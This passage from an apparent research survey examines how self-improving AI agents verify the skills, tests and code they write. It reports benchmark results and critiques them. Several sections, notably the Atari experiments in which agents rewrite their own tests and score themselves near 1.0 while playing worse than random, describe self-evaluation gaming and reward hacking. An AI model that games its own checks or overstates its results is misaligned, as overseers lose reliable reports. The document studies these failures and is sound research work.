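Figures from Zhao and colleagues show that frequent use is a poor sign of a skill's value, which matters because an agent without an outside check might keep the skills it uses most. GPT-5.3 Codex used its skills more than any other model and lost the most performance. Across all 11 models, the correlation between use and gain is about −0.2, which is hardly different from zero with so few models. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the agent used skills from Anthropic's Skill Creator method most often, 84% of the time, but had its lowest average accuracy with them.

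Models don't seem able to judge skills by reading them either. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 two skills for the same model and domain and asked which would perform better. It chose correctly in 46.4% of 151 pairs, which is about chance. When the skills differed by at least 5 points in actual benefit, it chose correctly in only 15.8% of pairs. A gate that relied on these judgments would favour the worse skills and leave the library worse than if there were no gate.

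The judge was much better at assessing skills by reading them when it had criteria based on measured results. Huang and colleagues compared good and bad skills and found that the ones with real benefit tended to describe specific ways to fail, give specific actions, and list risky actions to avoid. With these criteria, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 73.8% of the pairs. That figure is probably too high, because the criteria came from the same collection of skills as the pairs. But adding the criteria to the instructions for writing skills also raised performance in all nine cases tested, by 1.55 points on average.

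Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch with automatic checks that scored the text of skills on features such as clear interfaces and stated constraints. SkillSeekers had the lowest overall score of the five methods on these checks but the best results on the tasks.

### How much a better gate could recover

These benchmarks give good evidence that agents often store bad skills when they don't test what they write, and that neither a skill's text nor how often it is used reliably shows that it is bad. It is much less clear how much performance would improve if agents checked skills better before storing them.

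On SkillsBench, Codex scored 31.0 points lower with its own skills than with human-written ones. If the self-written skills caused the loss, a perfect gate could have recovered 11.3 of those points by rejecting all of them. Recovering any of the other 19.7 would have required good skills for the gate to accept. For example, a gate could not have supplied the right flood distribution if no skill creator had thought of it.

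The results of Huang and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much a gate could help with skills written from experience. The average gain over all 150 combinations is 2.3 points. A perfect gate that discarded every skill that lowered a score would have raised the average to 2.8 points, only half a point more. Choosing the best of the five available skills for each model and domain, or none if all of them hurt, would have raised it to 5.0. Both estimates are somewhat too high because the skills are picked using the test scores themselves, which favors lucky results. They suggest that a gate helps more when it can choose among several candidates, as the theory of filtering predicts.

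That estimate covers one skill per domain, used once. In a growing library, a bad skill can make later ones worse, so a gate might prevent a loss much larger than half a point. Existing benchmarks provide little evidence on this because many of them, as Li notes, report final performance and not how the library changed.

None of the comparisons changes only the check that decides which skills are kept. Human-written skills differ from self-written ones in both the knowledge they contain and how carefully someone has checked them. Feedback after a task improves both what the agent writes next and which skills it keeps. A low score for self-written skills could therefore reflect a limit on checking, knowledge, retrieval or the model's ability to follow its own instructions.

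## Skill-building systems with and without their checks

Some teams that build these agents have removed a check from their own system and measured how much performance dropped. These ablations isolate the effect of checking better than the benchmark comparisons do, because the model and the tasks stay the same. But a check in a working agent usually serves several functions, and removing it affects all of them.

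### Voyager's critic

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early skill-building system, an agent that plays Minecraft. The game has no fixed goal. Players gather materials and craft them into better tools, and Voyager was meant to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote a program to carry it out. The game ran the program and reported obstacles, such as needing two more planks. The code interpreter reported errors, such as a call for an item that doesn't exist.

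In Voyager, a second instance of GPT-4 acted as a critic. It received the task and the agent's current state, including its inventory, health and position, and judged whether the agent's program had completed the task. If not, it suggested what to do differently, and GPT-4 revised the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent requested another task. Voyager stored a program in its skill library only after the critic approved it, and retrieved the five most relevant programs for each new task.

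The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the earlier methods in the comparison. Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%, more than removing either of the other two kinds of feedback did.

The critic had an easier job than most judges in the experiments on self-judgement. The game keeps an exact inventory, so the critic could check whether the agent had made a shovel by looking for one in a list. It was a copy of the model that wrote the program, but it judged from evidence that neither copy could alter. It still sometimes failed to recognise string in the inventory, which spiders drop when they die, as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

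The 73% also reflects much more than the loss of a check on which programs enter the library. The critic also decided when the agent should move on or try again, and its advice helped GPT-4 fix failed programs. Without the critic, an agent may abandon unfinished tasks or keep repeating finished ones, even if every program in its library is sound. The experiment can't separate these effects because it counted the items the agent found, not the faulty programs it stored.

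Another experiment in the paper suggests that bad library entries explain only part of the fall. Wang, Xie and colleagues put the agent in a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. With its library, the agent averaged 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without the library, it averaged 26 to 36 but still completed 11 of its 12 attempts. Working without stored skills therefore mostly slowed the agent down, although a faulty skill could mislead it more than a missing one would.

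*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that writes small Python tools for later use. Li's survey lists unit tests as the check on these tools. A unit test gives a more definite result than a critic reading an inventory, but it covers only the cases someone has written down.

### A separate tester and a hidden test

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combined self-written tests with a hidden test that the agent could consult a few times. It built a separate skill for each of 85 tasks from SkillsBench, the benchmark on which unscreened self-written skills had lowered scores.

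A "generator" reads the task and some background documents, writes a skill consisting of instructions and scripts, and attempts the task with it. A separate session of the same model, the "surrogate verifier", then writes tests for the result. It has access to the task, the input files and the output, but not to the skill or the generator's reasoning. If a test fails, the verifier explains the likely cause and suggests changes, and the generator revises the skill.

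Once the output passes all the verifier's tests, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden tests, which act as the oracle and return only a pass or a fail. If the skill passes, the system keeps it and stops. Otherwise, the verifier writes more demanding tests and the cycle continues, with at most five rounds of hidden testing. If no version passes, the system keeps the one that scored highest.

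The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Condition | Self-written tests | Hidden-test verdicts while writing | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | No | No | 30.6% |
| Skills written in one pass | No | No | 32.0% |
| Skill-Creator, at least three rounds of self-testing | Yes | No | 34.1% |
| Background documents but no skills | No | No | 42.4% |
| CoEvoSkills without the verifier | No | Yes | 41.1% |
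| Full CoEvoSkills | Yes | Yes | 71.1% |
| Human-written skills | Not applicable | Not applicable | 53.5% |

Removing the verifier lowered performance by 30 points, but the hidden tests stayed in place. The generator could still submit up to five revisions and learn whether each one passed. The ablation therefore measures what detailed feedback adds when an oracle already determines whether a revision passes. The verdicts alone seem to have been nearly useless, since the agent did no better with them than when it only read the background documents. This fits the earlier findings on code repair and self-trained verifiers, where explanations of a fault mattered even when every verdict was correct.

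Both ablations were single runs, but a 30-point difference is about 25 tasks, and scores for skills written without verification varied by only 3 to 5 points between runs. Having fewer chances to revise probably doesn't explain the drop either, because the version without a verifier could revise five times, and the full system needed an average of only 4.1 rounds of checking per task.

The experiments don't include the opposite ablation, which would keep the verifier and remove the oracle. The closest is the Skill-Creator condition, in which the agent drafted, tested and refined its skills at least three times without any hidden test. The agent scored only 3.5 points more than with no skills, but it had no separate verifier, so the result doesn't show how much a verifier could help without the oracle.

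The oracle also makes the 71.1% hard to compare with other scores, because the same tests selected each skill and later scored it on the same task. The figure therefore measures how often an agent succeeds at a task after several graded attempts at it, and the agent might do much worse on new tasks. The human-written skills had not gone through this process, so the result only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that agents write better skills than people.

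Zhang, Fan and colleagues also gave the finished skills to six other models, which gained between 35 and 44 percentage points. Mistral Large 3, for example, went from 4.9% to 43.1%. The skills therefore don't depend on the model that wrote them. But the other models attempted the same tasks, and a skill containing most of the solution to one task would transfer between models just as well.

Some unreliable skills passed even the oracle's checks. For 75 of the 85 tasks, the loop ended with a skill that had passed the hidden tests. If all those skills had worked every time, the final score would have been at least 88%. The actual score was 71.1%, so they can have worked in at most about 81% of later runs. Even when a hidden test correctly judges one output, the agent may follow the same skill differently the next time. Running each candidate several times would expose more of these failures.

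Zhang, Fan and colleagues give an example in which the verifier made both kinds of error. The agent had to work out a planet's orbital period from changes in a star's brightness. The verifier accepted any answer within 1% of its own estimate, but the hidden test required five correct decimals. An imprecise answer therefore passed all 15 of the verifier's tests and failed the hidden one. Two rounds later, the agent gave the period as 3.24156 days. The verifier had calculated 3.24158 by a cruder method, so it rejected the more accurate answer.

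The agent solved this task by switching to a better algorithm. According to the case study, it switched because the hidden tests had twice returned a score of 75%. A score gives more information than the single pass or fail in the description of the method, so the oracle may have helped somewhat more than the design implies.

### What other gates observe

An agent exploring an ordinary website has no hidden test to check its work against. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o explored websites, proposed useful functions and practised them. A model judge used the task, the actions with screenshots, and the results of running the code to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. GPT-4o then turned successful attempts into Python functions. A program scanned each function for common mistakes, and the system test-ran it, with model-chosen inputs if the function needed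 any.

The website determines whether such a function runs, since clicking a missing button fails regardless of the model's output. But a model still judged whether the function did what its name described. With the resulting library, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 22.6% to 29.8% on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and from 40.2% to 56.2% on 57 tasks on four live websites, where people judged the outcomes. The weaker GPT-4o-mini improved from 9.2% to 14.1% on WebArena when it used the functions that GPT-4o had written. All of these figures compare having a library with having none, so they don't isolate the effect of the gate.

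Agent Skill Induction, the web agent that wrote `search_reviews()`, uses a similar gate. Li attributes part of its advantage over skills written as text to running its programs before storing them.

Other systems measure a skill's effect on validation tasks separate from those used to write it. EvoSkill (Alzubi and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses failures by comparing the agent's work with correct answers, then scores each candidate skill on held-out tasks. It keeps the Pareto front, which is the set of candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Li reports that a greedier rule let redundant and conflicting skills build up. EvoSkill gained 7.3 points on one question-answering benchmark and 12.1 on another, but those gains appear to come from the whole system, including its access to correct answers.

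SkillGen's gate scores a skill by the number of failures it repairs minus the number of successes it breaks. A skill that fixes 12 tasks and spoils 9 scores only 3, but a check limited to tasks the agent used to fail would miss the 9 it spoiled. SkillOpt improves a skill document through small edits that add, delete or replace passages, and it keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. Li describes both gates but doesn't report what happens without them.

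Two other systems follow much the same rule. *VeriSkill* (2026), which concerns skills for proving programs correct, requires that an edit strictly improve results on the validation tasks and leave the tasks themselves intact, presumably to prevent the agent from passing a task by weakening it. *WikiSkill* (2026) scores the agent's entire set of skills after each edit and restores the previous set if the gate rejects the change. Both record rejected edits so the agent can learn from them without adopting them.

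| System | Evidence the gate uses | What settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | The state of the game | A model's reading of that state |
| Agent Skill Induction | A rerun of the original task | Browser checks and a model |
| SkillWeaver | Actions, screenshots and test runs | A model, once the code runs |
| CoEvoSkills | Self-written tests, then hidden tests | The benchmark's hidden tests |
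| EvoSkill | Results on held-out tasks | Known answers |
| SkillGen | Failures repaired and successes broken | The difference between the two |
| SkillOpt, VeriSkill, WikiSkill | Results on validation tasks | A comparison with an earlier score |

A validation score can mislead too, because an agent's results vary between runs. Suppose an agent solves each of 20 validation tasks half the time, and the gate runs each task once. A useless edit then has a 44% chance of beating the previous score by luck. After ten useless edits, the best score so far will average about 13.5 out of 20, although the agent still solves only half the tasks on average. Real agents pass or fail many tasks consistently, which makes the effect smaller. Repeated runs reduce it further, and a final test on tasks not used for selection shows how much of the gain was real.

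### Admitting a skill and taking it back

A gate can also admit a skill provisionally and remove it if later results are poor. This suits changes whose effects are hard to predict, such as reorganising a library in which many functions call one another. The system in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026), PSN, takes this approach when reorganising its library while the agent works. For instance, if one function is a special case of another, PSN can rewrite the two as a single function with an extra setting. After a skill succeeds, PSN looks for such opportunities among the functions directly linked to that skill and the five others most similar to it in meaning.

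As mentioned earlier, PSN undoes any of these rewrites if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. With only three tasks, a single new failure is enough to exceed that limit. Suppose the agent had just passed all three, but normally fails 10% of its tasks for unrelated reasons. PSN would then undo 27% of harmless rewrites. If a harmful rewrite doubled the failure rate to 20%, PSN would undo it 49% of the time. Using more tasks would better distinguish harmful rewrites from harmless ones, but the agent would have to work with a possibly harmful rewrite for longer.

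*Verilog-Evolve* (2026) describes an agent that writes hardware designs and, in one of its modes, tests new skills before adopting them. Each candidate skill waits in a queue while separate programs replay earlier cases, once with the current skill and once with the candidate. The programs approve the candidate if its average quality is no worse than the current skill's and exceeds a minimum. The agent uses the current skill until the programs approve a replacement, so a bad candidate does no harm while it waits.

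A gate that accepts any skill that is "no worse" can keep far more skills than one that requires "strictly better". Li summarises SWE-Skills-Bench, which tested 49 publicly available software-engineering skills on about 565 tasks. The average gain was 1.2%, with 39 skills making no difference and three making the agent worse. A gate with accurate scores would therefore keep 46 skills if it required only that a skill do no harm, and seven if it required an improvement.

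### Does some checking beat none?

Li concludes from the surveyed papers that adding some verification where there was none is usually valuable, and gives this pattern one of the survey's highest evidence grades. But where an agent already tests skills by running them, Li expects that extra runs may help less than removing poor skills or ranking the remaining ones better. Strict filters can also discard skills that matter only on rare tasks, because the validation set may not include those tasks. For agents that store past cases instead of procedures, the main question before storing a case is whether it is relevant.

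Two of the studies behind this conclusion support it less directly than Li's survey suggests. Li calls the CoEvoSkills experiment the cleanest ablation of a verifier in the literature, but the same hidden tests decided which skills were admitted with and without the verifier. Li also says that in a SkillWeaver ablation, removing practice and verification made the agent do worse on its hardest tasks than it did with no library, but the experiments in Zheng and colleagues' SkillWeaver paper don't include that comparison.

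None of these ablations changes only the gate and leaves the agent's feedback and task selection alone. EvoSkill's comparison with a greedier rule comes closest, but even the greedy rule involves a check. Some checking probably still helps, since results from many different systems agree and unscreened skills often did harm on the benchmarks. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The two largest effects, 73% in Voyager and 30 points in CoEvoSkills, both include the value of feedback that helps the agent write better skills.

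### Finding the right skill in a large library

A library of sound skills is of little use if the agent can't pick the right one. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested skill selection with artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a request and a list of short skill descriptions, and had to name the matching skill. The experiment included no faulty skills and didn't run any skills, so it measured only selection.

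Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills. Accuracy then declined, and reached about 20% with 200 skills. The results closely fit the curve

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The fitted value of κ was 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o, so the stronger model had no advantage here. Xiaoxiao Li describes the pattern as a phase transition, meaning a sudden change at a critical size. The fitted curve looks more gradual than that, as it passes through roughly 90% at 20 skills, 60% at 64 and 20% at 200.

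Li's survey cites a much milder decline for the same study, with accuracy of 92% at 64 skills, 78% at 128 and 64% at 256. The January 2026 version of the paper does not include a library of 256 skills, and its curve implies an accuracy of about 14% at that size. The survey's numbers may come from a later version with different conditions. Both sets of figures show accuracy falling, but they differ too much to establish a safe limit on the number of skills for a working agent.

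Similar descriptions seem to reduce accuracy more than the number of skills alone. In another experiment, Xiaoxiao Li gave some skills close competitors, such as a skill that averages numbers alongside one that adds them. The models always chose correctly among 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower when the 20 were made up of ten skills and one competitor for each. With two competitors for each of the ten skills, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 37%. Longer instructions for each skill made no clear difference.

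These results are the best evidence that retrieval can limit an agent separately from checking. Every skill in the experiment was legitimate, so a perfect gate that judged skills one at a time would have admitted them all, and the models would still have chosen badly. The practical effect is harder to estimate. Both models are old, and a wrong choice may do little harm in a real library where two similar skills can both do the job. But agents that write a new skill after almost every task, as the weaker models did on SkillFlow, are likely to produce the kind of near-duplicates that led to the bad choices.

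Such failures also occur with real skills. Zheng and colleagues describe a task to save a hamburger recipe, in which GPT-4o didn't recognise a suitable search function in the library. In another case, it chose the right function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing. Li cites SRA-Bench, a benchmark with 26,262 skills, on which agents loaded skills at similar rates whether or not they needed one, and whether or not the right one was available.

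It can help to organise skills into categories, so that an agent chooses a category first and then a skill within it, and never compares too many at once. Xiaoxiao Li's initial results support this approach. SkillRouter searches the full text of about 80,000 skills, because short descriptions leave out details that distinguish similar ones. A gate that scores the whole library together, as WikiSkill's does, can also help.

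Checking and retrieval overlap most when an agent tidies its existing library. AutoRefine (Qiu and colleagues, 2026) regularly removes weak skills and merges similar ones. Li reports that switching this off lowered the pass rate on a travel-planning benchmark from 35.6% to 31.1%. The library grew to about 4.5 times the size, and the measure of how much of it the agent used fell from 0.71 to 0.08. The lower pass rate could come from bad advice that stayed in the library or from good advice that the agent no longer found. Separating these causes would require an experiment in which the agent keeps the larger library but always receives the right skill for the task.

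## Long runs in which an agent rewrites its own tests

Most of the gates described so far stay the same while the library grows. Guo and colleagues studied agents that can rewrite both a program and the tests used to judge it. The agents wrote programs to play five Atari games, starting each run with a weak program and a small set of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the current program, its tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests.

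The tests gave the program a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests it passed. A hidden evaluation measured the program's actual performance as its average game score over 30 complete games. The agent never saw this result, and the system did not use it to choose which programs to keep.

### High self-scores and poor play

Seven models worked on all five games with no protection against bad changes. All 35 pairings of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final programs played worse than random.

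| Game | Random play | Human player | Final programs, worst to best | Programs below random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 0.0 to 19.1 | 1 of 7 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 to −16.2 | 6 of 7 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 0 to 310 | 3 of 7 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 to 110 | 3 of 7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 180 to 1,572 | 2 of 7 |

The count of 15 makes the Pong results look slightly worse than they are, because the six programs that lost every point were only 0.3 points below random play. Qwen3.6-Plus wrote four of the other nine. Still, no program matched the human score in any of the five games, although GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its own tests in all of them.

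A model can report its test results accurately and still score itself too highly. For example, a Breakout program could pass a test that checks whether the paddle moves towards the ball, even if the paddle arrives too late to hit it.

Guo and colleagues distinguish failure to discover a good program from failure to retain one. Most of the Pong runs look like failures to discover, because the programs never learned to play, even though they scored nearly full marks on their own tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to retain a good program in a Breakout run, where the real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2 while the self-score stayed near 1.00. A better gate could have kept the program that scored 18.1, but it could not have helped in those Pong runs, which had no good program to keep.

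The hidden evaluation also changed how the games behaved without the agents' knowledge. For instance, a game might sometimes repeat the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so a program that times its paddle movements exactly would overshoot the ball. Neither the agents nor an independent tester with the same information could have anticipated this in their tests. Some of the gap between the agents' self-scores and their results in the hidden evaluation may therefore come from missing information rather than leniency toward their own work. Scoring the same programs under the ordinary rules as well would help separate the two causes.

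### Rules for accepting a change

Guo and colleagues compared five acceptance rules on Breakout against having no protection. One rule let the agent change its tests only by making them stronger. Another required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. A third accepted a change only if it passed the agent's own tests, and otherwise restored the previous program and tests.

The remaining two rules used an external audit, which played the current program and the proposed one in hidden games. These games were separate from the agent's tests and from the final evaluation. The audit accepted the new program if

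new score ≥ current score − max(δ_min, ρ × |current score|)

where δ_min and ρ set how large a drop it tolerates. With a tolerance of 10%, chosen here only for illustration, the replacement for a program that scored 14 would need at least 12.6. Small losses can add up under this rule, because it compares each program with the current one and not with the best so far. Five successive drops of 10% would take the score from 14 to about 8.

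In the sealed version of the audit, which the paper calls SEAL, the agent learned only whether the audit had accepted its change. In the other version, it also saw the audit's scores. The table gives average real scores over three runs.

| Model | No protection | Stronger tests only | Must beat baseline | Own gate with rollback | Sealed audit | Audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
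| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

All six models scored higher with the sealed audit than with no protection. If the audit made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 64. Requiring stronger tests, or a win over the baseline, lowered the score for four of the six. A stricter test can still measure the wrong thing, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while playing much worse than the program it replaces.

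The five models with complete results scored an average of 9.8 with no protection, 9.6 with the agent's own gate and 21.6 with the sealed audit. These results strongly favour an external check, but the agents did not propose the same number of programs under each rule, so some of the audit's advantage could come from trying more programs.

### The same number of attempts

A smaller Breakout pilot gave every rule the same number of proposals, and the agent's own gate did far better.

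| Model | No protection | Own gate with rollback | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

The sealed audit raised the average by 7.7 points. With the agent's own gate and no external check, the gain was 6.2 points, about four fifths as large.

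The own gate also kept good programs almost as well as the audit did. With no protection, the final program scored on average 6.9 points below the best program of the same run. This loss was 0.5 points with the own gate and 0.4 with the audit. Nearly all of the audit's advantage over the own gate came from a higher peak, as the best program in each run averaged 15.7 with the audit and 14.4 with the own gate. The audit may have given the agent better programs to build on, but four pairs of results are too few to rule out luck.

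The pilot therefore fits the weaker conclusion that an agent needs a way to return to an earlier version, and that an external check may choose the version better than the agent does. It doesn't support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that an outside signal is necessary.

The two Breakout experiments also gave different results. GPT-5.5 with its own gate averaged 7.2 in the larger one and scored 19.9 in the pilot, while MiniMax with the sealed audit went from 13.5 to 2.5. The pilot probably had one run per entry, because its DeepSeek score without protection matches that of the single run described above. Even the three-run averages are unreliable, since Doubao's average of 35.1 with the sealed audit comes from runs that spanned 52 points.

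On the other games, the paper compares the sealed audit only with no protection, so it's unclear how well the agent's own gate would have worked. Agents did better with the audit in 9 of 12 comparisons, the same in 2 and worse in 1. One of the wins is doubtful because GPT-5.5 scored 801 on Ms. Pac-Man with the audit, but the paper gives its unprotected score as 779 in one place and 879 in another.

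The audit could also be wrong. In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek, it accepted a program because the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, although the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, which scored only 5.7 to 8.0 on the audit. Those rejections were probably right, but they left the real score at 13.8.

### Rewriting the agent under a fixed score

Other systems let an agent rewrite its own tools and working methods while outside benchmarks score the result. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the best version so far reviews the record of earlier versions, picks an improvement and edits its own code. Benchmark results make up half of each version's score, and speed and low cost make up the rest. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent gave itself better editing tools and a way to find where a name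 is defined in the code.

The agent's best result on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks was 53%, up from 17%. But every round used the same 50 tasks, and scores varied a lot. The version just before the best one scored 27%. Robeyns and colleagues note that much of the early gain came from faster editing, which helped the agent finish within a five-minute limit. A separate run on competition mathematics and hard science questions brought little improvement.

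Two of the four benchmarks in the main run were part of the agent's own codebase, and the agent had assembled them under human direction. But their answers came from real software repositories, so the agent couldn't raise its score just by deciding that a different answer was right.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change helps. The Darwin version replaces proof with benchmark results. It keeps an archive of every version that runs and can still edit code, including versions that score worse than their parents. Versions with high scores and few offspring are more likely to produce the next one. The agent can't change the archive or these selection rules.

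The archive keeps old versions, so a bad new version never erases a good one. It also avoids a problem with strict gates. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a gate that rejected every drop in score would have blocked the lineage that led to that agent. A variant that always built on its latest working version did worse.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that their agents also improved on benchmarks that the search hadn't used. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer method that rewrites an agent's harness and found no gains on tasks held out from the search. They split 89 command-line tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. The table compares the results, and its last row averages three models.

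| System | Who controls the score | Tasks used in the search | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Self-Improving Coding Agent | Outside benchmarks, plus two in the agent's code | 17% to 53% | Not tested |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench run | Outside benchmark | 20.0% to 50.0% | 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot run | Outside benchmark | 14.0% to 38.0% | 20.0% to 24.5% on SWE-bench |
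| Harness evolution, tested by Wang, Zhu and colleagues | The benchmark's tests | 67.6% to 69.7%, in a separate run on all 89 tasks | 63.2% to 63.2% |

Scores on tasks used in a search tend to overstate the gain. The Polyglot agent improved by 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided its search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the tests come from outside, the agent can't make them easier, but it can still adapt to those particular tests.

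Wang, Zhu and colleagues also ran harness evolution without test results, so the agent had only its own judgement. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, and the average over three models fell from 68.2% to 67.4%. Making five separate attempts at each task and letting the model pick one raised the average to 72.3%.

The gains were much larger in long, unfamiliar games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 on ARC-AGI-3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write itself notes, skills and tools during play. The games gave it detailed feedback that it couldn't alter. However, it improved on the same games that produced its score, so the result shows that it adapted to each game, not that what it learned transfers to new ones.

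Several successors changed the search method. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a version partly by the success of its descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent edit the improvement procedure itself. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the focus has shifted to harnesses since 2026, and newer designs include validation gates.

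The newer evidence on unseen tasks is mixed. Unlike Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *ModularRSI* (2026) finds consistent gains on unseen tasks and with other models, and it keeps its search tasks separate from the benchmarks it reports. *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps an edit only if results don't get worse, and it improved results for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. However, it appears to apply this rule to the held-out tasks as well, which would make them a less independent test.

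### Improvement without task scores

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed task scores from the search. Their system, ELITE, proposes seven changes to an agent's code and builds each one separately. The model then reads the resulting programs, decides which ideas work together and writes a new version that combines them. Fixed scripts check that this version runs, keeps the required interfaces and can use its tools, but not whether it solves tasks better.

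With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the agent's score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley machines reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but unlike ELITE, they had used those tasks in their search. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which none of the three had used, ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points, while the scores of the other two changed by less than 1.5 points.

This is good evidence that a coding agent can improve a great deal without an outside measure of its performance. The agent still depended on simpler outside checks, which were fixed scripts. When Ren and colleagues removed these scripts, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

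The starting agent also seems to have been easy to improve. In one run, six of the seven separate changes behind the first accepted update raised the Pro score from 60.0% to between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other cut it to 3.3%. When most proposals are good, a gate is useful mainly for rejecting the few that do serious damage. By contrast, all 19 of the Breakout agent's later proposals in the long audited run looked much worse than the program it already had.

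### Letting the evaluator improve

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), changes the evaluators along with the agents they judge. In its programming experiments, one part of the system writes code and another reviews it. The reviewer's verdicts guide the search alongside the benchmark's tests.

The reviewer stays fixed for a period while the system tests possible replacements on a separate set of code changes with known verdicts. A replacement takes over only if it scores better than the current reviewer. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because the two reviewers' scores aren't comparable. A reviewer can't win by being lenient, because one that approved everything would be right only half the time on a labelled set with equal numbers of good and bad changes.

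The resulting agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. An agent from a similar search without an evolving reviewer solved 75.0%. The published percentages for both agents are all multiples of 1/28, so the test may have had as few as 28 tasks, in which case the difference is two tasks.

Iacob and colleagues also applied the method to writing scientific papers and mathematical proofs, where no benchmark can score the work directly. Using similar resources for search, the method raised the share of papers accepted by a panel of four AI reviewers from 21.8% to 38.8%. No person judged the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the same system as the writer. The proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the agent's own grader on the panel, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, so the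 agent's apparent advantage depended on that grader.

The paper-reviewing experiment shows that an outside reference can fail to catch a flaw in an evaluator. One reviewer, chosen for its agreement with real acceptance decisions, accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both groups at similar rates, but it matched the real decisions less often because it rejected more papers overall.

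### Training on code the model has approved

The systems above do not change the model's weights. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four small models on code that the models had written. In each of five rounds, a filter chose 5,000 programs for the next round of training. Outside filters checked whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. Self-filters used the model's own scores, such as how much higher it scored the label "good" than "bad".

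On outside benchmarks, every model got worse under every filter. The table gives scores on HumanEval+, a set of programming exercises with more thorough tests than the original HumanEval.

| Model | Before training | No filter | Best outside filter | Best self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
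| Code Llama 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Song, Cai and Zhao argue that stable training of this kind needs verification from outside the model. They prove that a self-filter has no effect once it gives the same score to every program the model is likely to write. They also report that one self-filter's scores rose while the model's real performance fell. After five rounds, 32.0% of the programs that Qwen's self-filter accepted would run, about the same as the 33.4% with no filter.

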